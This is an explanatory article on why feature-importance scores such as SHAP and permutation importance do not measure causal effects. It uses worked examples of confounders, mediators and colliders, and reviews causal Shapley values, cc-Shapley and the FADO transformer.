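Suppose smoking (U) causes both tobacco stains (X = U + e) and lung damage (Y = U + e′), where U, e and e′ are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. A study records the stains and the lung damage but not the smoking. The covariance of X and Y is 1 and the variance of X is 2, so a regression of Y on X has a slope of 0.5. Shuffling the stains raises the mean squared error from 1.5 to 2.5, so the permutation importance of X is 2 × 0.5² × 2 = 1. But X does not appear in the formula for Y, so removing the stains would not change the lung damage. Smoking is a confounder, a common cause of the feature and the outcome. Collecting more cases would make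 the estimate of 0.5 more precise but would not remove the confounding.

If the study had recorded smoking, the regression would give U a coefficient of 1 and X a coefficient of 0. One of the simulations by Raskutti and colleagues contains six features that are each a noisy copy of a hidden cause of the outcome. All six are relevant in the marginal, conditional, predictive and functional senses, but none has a causal effect. Ranking them above the noise features is therefore correct under those four definitions of importance but wrong under the causal one.

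The same figures can also come from quite different processes:

| How the data arise | Slope of Y on X | Permutation importance | Effect on Y of raising X by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = U + e, Y = U + e′ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = 0.5X + noise | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| X = 0.5Y + noise | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the noise has a variance of 1.5 and the variable on the right has a variance of 2. In every row, X and Y both have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1. Since everything is normally distributed, the three processes produce data with the same distribution, so no score calculated from X and Y can distinguish them.

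In the third row, the model uses an effect to predict its cause, as doctors do when they diagnose a disease from a symptom. Suppose 10% of patients have an infection, and 90% of them have a cough, compared with 10% of the other patients. The chance of infection is then 50% with a cough and 1.2% without one. A high score for cough is therefore correct in a diagnostic model, but cough medicine would not cure the infection. The diagnosis code C77 in the Hungarian cancer study may be a similar case.

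The opposite error is also possible, because a real cause can score zero. Suppose salt intake X raises blood pressure M, which damages the arteries, Y:

M = X + noise and Y = M + noise

Blood pressure (M) is a mediator, a step on the path from salt (X) to the outcome (Y). A regression on both features gives blood pressure a coefficient of 1 and salt a coefficient of 0, and salt also scores zero under shuffling and refitting. Yet one more unit of salt raises the outcome by one unit on average, and if the analyst drops blood pressure from the model, the coefficient of salt becomes 1. Raskutti and colleagues give a version without noise, in which M is an exact copy of X and a fitted model could use either one. The zero is correct for the direct effect of salt, with blood pressure held fixed, but it would badly mislead a health department deciding whether to campaign against salt.

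### Why one regression can't answer for every feature

Medical researchers often list all the coefficients of one regression in a table and interpret each as the effect of its own variable, as *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains. The epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland described this error in 2013, and it became known as the Table 2 fallacy. It is an error because a single regression adjusts each feature for all the others, but different features need different adjustments.

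Suppose body weight W raises blood pressure P, and both strain the heart, Y:

P = W + noise and Y = W + P + noise

The regression gives both features a coefficient of 1, so they look equally important. The coefficient for blood pressure is its whole effect on strain, because the model adjusts for weight, which affects both blood pressure and strain. But the coefficient for weight is only its direct effect. One more unit of weight also raises blood pressure by one unit, which adds another unit of strain, so the total effect of weight is 2. To estimate that total, an analyst has to fit a second regression that leaves out blood pressure.

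The coefficient of weight can even get the wrong sign. Suppose weight acts only through blood pressure, and an unrecorded gene V raises both blood pressure and strain:

P = W + V + noise and Y = P + V + noise

If W, V and the noise terms are independent with a variance of 1, the regression predicts 1.5P − 0.5W. Weight appears to protect the heart, although its total effect is +1. Among people with the same blood pressure, the heavier ones carry less of the harmful gene on average, because their weight accounts for more of the pressure. Blood pressure is a collider here because weight and the gene both cause it, and holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes.

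This is a general problem in studies of a single exposure, such as a drug. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes that each confounder's coefficient depends on the exposure being in the model, and the exposure is one of the confounder's own effects. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* advises stroke researchers that such coefficients aren't worth reporting. A bar chart of SHAP or permutation scores gives every feature a number from one model, so reading the whole chart causally repeats the Table 2 fallacy.

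### Agreement between models

With enough data on stained fingers, a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network would all learn to predict about 0.5X. Each would give the stains a permutation importance of about 1, and all three would be equally misleading as guides to treatment. Their agreement is not evidence of a causal effect, because all three lack data on smoking.

Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI*, present agreement of this kind as support for a causal graph. They applied an algorithm that infers such a graph from patterns of independence in the data to records of 891 Titanic passengers. The graph highlighted sex, ticket class and age as causes of survival, and the same three features stood out in a decision tree and in the SHAP values of a random forest.

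The three features may well have affected who got into a lifeboat. But all the methods relied on associations in the same 891 records, so they would probably also have agreed on a feature that was associated with survival without affecting it. The analysis also required every arrow between a feature and survival to point towards survival. That is sensible for a shipwreck, but if the outcome were a disease and the features were its symptoms, the same rule would show any symptom linked to the disease as a cause of it.

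### When an association does identify an effect

An experiment can separate the cases that observational data can't. Let Yˣ be the outcome a person would have if X were set to x. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature is marginally irrelevant exactly when it is causally irrelevant, under three conditions:

1. **Randomisation:** chance assigns the value of X, so X is independent of Yˣ.
2. **Consistency:** a person who receives the value x has the outcome Yˣ.
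3. **Positivity:** every value under comparison has some chance of being assigned.

The proof takes one line:

P(Y | X = x) = P(Yˣ | X = x) = P(Yˣ)

The first step uses consistency and the second uses randomisation. Positivity guarantees that there are people with X = x to observe. The difference in outcomes between the groups is then the causal effect.

The result covers only the feature that the experimenters randomised, so in a drug trial the patients' ages are still observational data. It also covers only that feature's marginal association with the outcome. If a model of a blood pressure drug trial uses both the treatment and the blood pressure measured afterwards, the treatment may score close to zero even though the drug works.

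Without randomisation, researchers need a causal graph they can defend and an adjustment that follows from it. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, with these risks of death:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 30% | 40% |
| Mild cases | 5% | 10% |
| All patients, as observed | 25% | 16% |
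| All patients, after adjustment | 17.5% | 25% |

The drug helps in both groups, yet treated patients die more often because more of them were severely ill to begin with. The adjusted figures use the same mix of severe and mild cases in both columns:

P(Y | X set to x) = Σ P(Y | x, u) × P(u)

where u is the severity. The observed figures weight the same risks by P(u | x), the mix among patients who actually had that treatment.

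The adjusted figures are causal effects only if severity is the sole common cause of treatment and death, or if the study has recorded and adjusted for any others. Each group must also contain both treated and untreated patients. According to *Reflection on modern methods*, researchers can partly test these assumptions by checking whether variables are independent where a causal graph implies they should be, and can use sensitivity analyses to estimate how much bias an unmeasured confounder might add. Software can't choose the adjustment by itself because, as *What question are we trying to answer?* warns, an algorithm can't distinguish confounders from colliders or mediators. A person has to know, for example, whether a nurse measured the blood pressure before or after the treatment.

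### Causal Shapley values

Some newer methods build causal knowledge into the importance score. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, keep the Shapley formula but change the value function to

v(S) = average of f(X) when the features in S are set to x_S in the world

Changing a feature in the real world also changes the features it affects. To calculate those changes, the analyst needs to know the causal graph of the features.

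In the salt example, the model predicts blood pressure (M) and ignores salt intake (X). For a patient whose salt intake is 2 above average and whose blood pressure is 3 above average, marginal SHAP gives salt 0 and blood pressure 3. In the causal version, setting salt first raises the expected prediction by 2, because blood pressure rises with it, but setting salt after blood pressure adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives salt 1 and blood pressure 2, so salt gets some credit for its effect on the prediction through blood pressure.

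A causal Shapley value still explains the model's prediction, not the outcome. In the example of stained fingers, setting X to 2 raises the prediction by 1, so stains get a causal Shapley value of 1 although they harm nobody. Raskutti and colleagues add that a feature gets zero if setting it never changes the average prediction, but a zero can also arise when positive and negative contributions cancel. They know of no evidence on how often this happens.

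### cc-Shapley and the breakfast example

*cc-Shapley* addresses the false associations that colliders create. In its main example, a patient takes a blood glucose test for diabetes but has eaten breakfast. Glucose G depends on the carbohydrates eaten, C, and on whether the patient has diabetes, Y:

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Carbohydrate intake (C) averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25 and is unrelated to diabetes. The log-odds of diabetes are then approximately 0.4 × (G − 0.4C − 109), where G is the glucose reading. If G is 130, the risk is 87% when C is 40 but only 1% when C is 80, because a large breakfast explains the high reading. A correct model therefore has a negative coefficient for carbohydrates, and a careless reader could conclude that a big breakfast prevents diabetes.

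The remedy is to treat the other features as set and not merely observed. The importance of feature Xⱼ in the context of a set S is

average of Y given Xⱼ, with S set − average of Y with S set

and the Shapley formula averages this over all sets S. If an experimenter sets the glucose level, it no longer carries any trace of breakfast or diabetes, so knowing C adds nothing. For the patient with G = 130 and C = 80, ordinary Shapley values are about −8 percentage points for carbohydrates and −6 for glucose. The new values are 0 and −6. They no longer add up to the prediction minus the average, which is −14 points, so a chart of them can't serve as a breakdown of the prediction.

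According to *cc-Shapley*, causal Shapley values still give carbohydrates a negative score in this example, because they explain the model. Do-Shapley, a variant by Jung and colleagues, sets all the features and looks at the outcome. It gives both carbohydrates and glucose a score of zero, which is causally correct because neither causes diabetes in this example, but doesn't help a doctor who wants to know which measurement indicates the disease. The new score measures how informative a feature is about the outcome, so glucose remains important even though lowering it would not remove the disease.

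The main test used 3,000 randomly generated linear models with eight features each. It compared a feature's coefficient on its own with its coefficient after a second feature was added to the model. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while setting it changed almost nothing. In a separate simulation of diabetes, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, and the new ones restored the positive association. For eight proteins with a published causal graph, the new method moved two proteins' scores closer to their one-at-a-time associations. The protein result is weaker evidence, because the method is designed to remove such differences and nobody knows the true scores.

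The method needs the causal graph and assumes there are no hidden confounders. In the linear simulations, an algorithm recovered the graph from the data, but that algorithm requires noise that is not normally distributed. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of features. Eight features give 1,024 combinations of a feature and a context, and each requires fitted models.

### FADO

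Flaxman and colleagues try to do without a graph. FADO is a transformer trained on simulated tables from 11 families of causal models. Because the simulator knows each true effect, the network can learn to estimate, for every feature,

(average of Y with Xⱼ set to +1 − average of Y with Xⱼ set to −1) / standard deviation of Y

with features on a standardised scale. The user supplies only an ordinary table of data. The causal assumptions are still there, but they are now in the mix of simulations used for training.

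Flaxman and colleagues prove that the best possible network of this kind gives the average effect over all the causal models that could have produced the table, weighted by how plausible training makes each one. For the three processes with a slope of 0.5, the true effect on FADO's scale is 1 if X causes Y and 0 in the other two cases. If training made the three processes equally likely, the best network would give 0.33, which is wrong for all of them, and more data would not improve it.

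The tests on new simulated datasets fit this account. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true effects for 500 five-feature causal models of each kind. LiNGAM is an algorithm that infers the direction of causation from the shape of non-normal noise.

| Method | Linear, normal noise | Linear, non-normal noise | Hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FADO | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| LiNGAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
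| Correlation with the outcome | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Permutation importance | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

SHAP and permutation importance reflect causal effects less accurately here than plain correlation does, possibly because a model that includes every feature assigns less importance to causes that act through mediators. FADO does far better, but it was tested on tables from the same families of simulations as its training data.

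Harder tests used real measurements with a simulated outcome and added misleading columns whose true effect was zero. FADO's estimates were below 0.01 for columns of pure noise. For a column calculated from the outcome, they were between 0.46 and 1.10 when there was no hidden confounding, compared with 1.04 to 1.84 from an ordinary regression. But FADO did worse than the regression on proxies of true causes, with estimates of 0.23 to 0.53, while the regression's were below 0.02. These figures don't support Flaxman and colleagues' description of FADO as zeroing out proxies.

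The clearest failure came from a marketing experiment in which a company randomly chose which customers received an e-mail and recorded who then visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column equal to the outcome plus noise. SHAP ranked that column first, and FADO also gave it a large effect, 1.03, although the true effect was zero. FADO estimated the e-mail's effect at −0.01, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.09, so it missed the only real treatment in the table.

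FADO did better on 124 other randomised trials that had no added columns. Its estimates for the treatment had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual differences between the trial groups. CausalPFN, a network designed for a known treatment, reached 0.96, whereas FADO's input did not identify the treatment column. Researchers running a trial know which column is the treatment, and they can estimate the treatment's effect by subtracting one group's average outcome from the other's.
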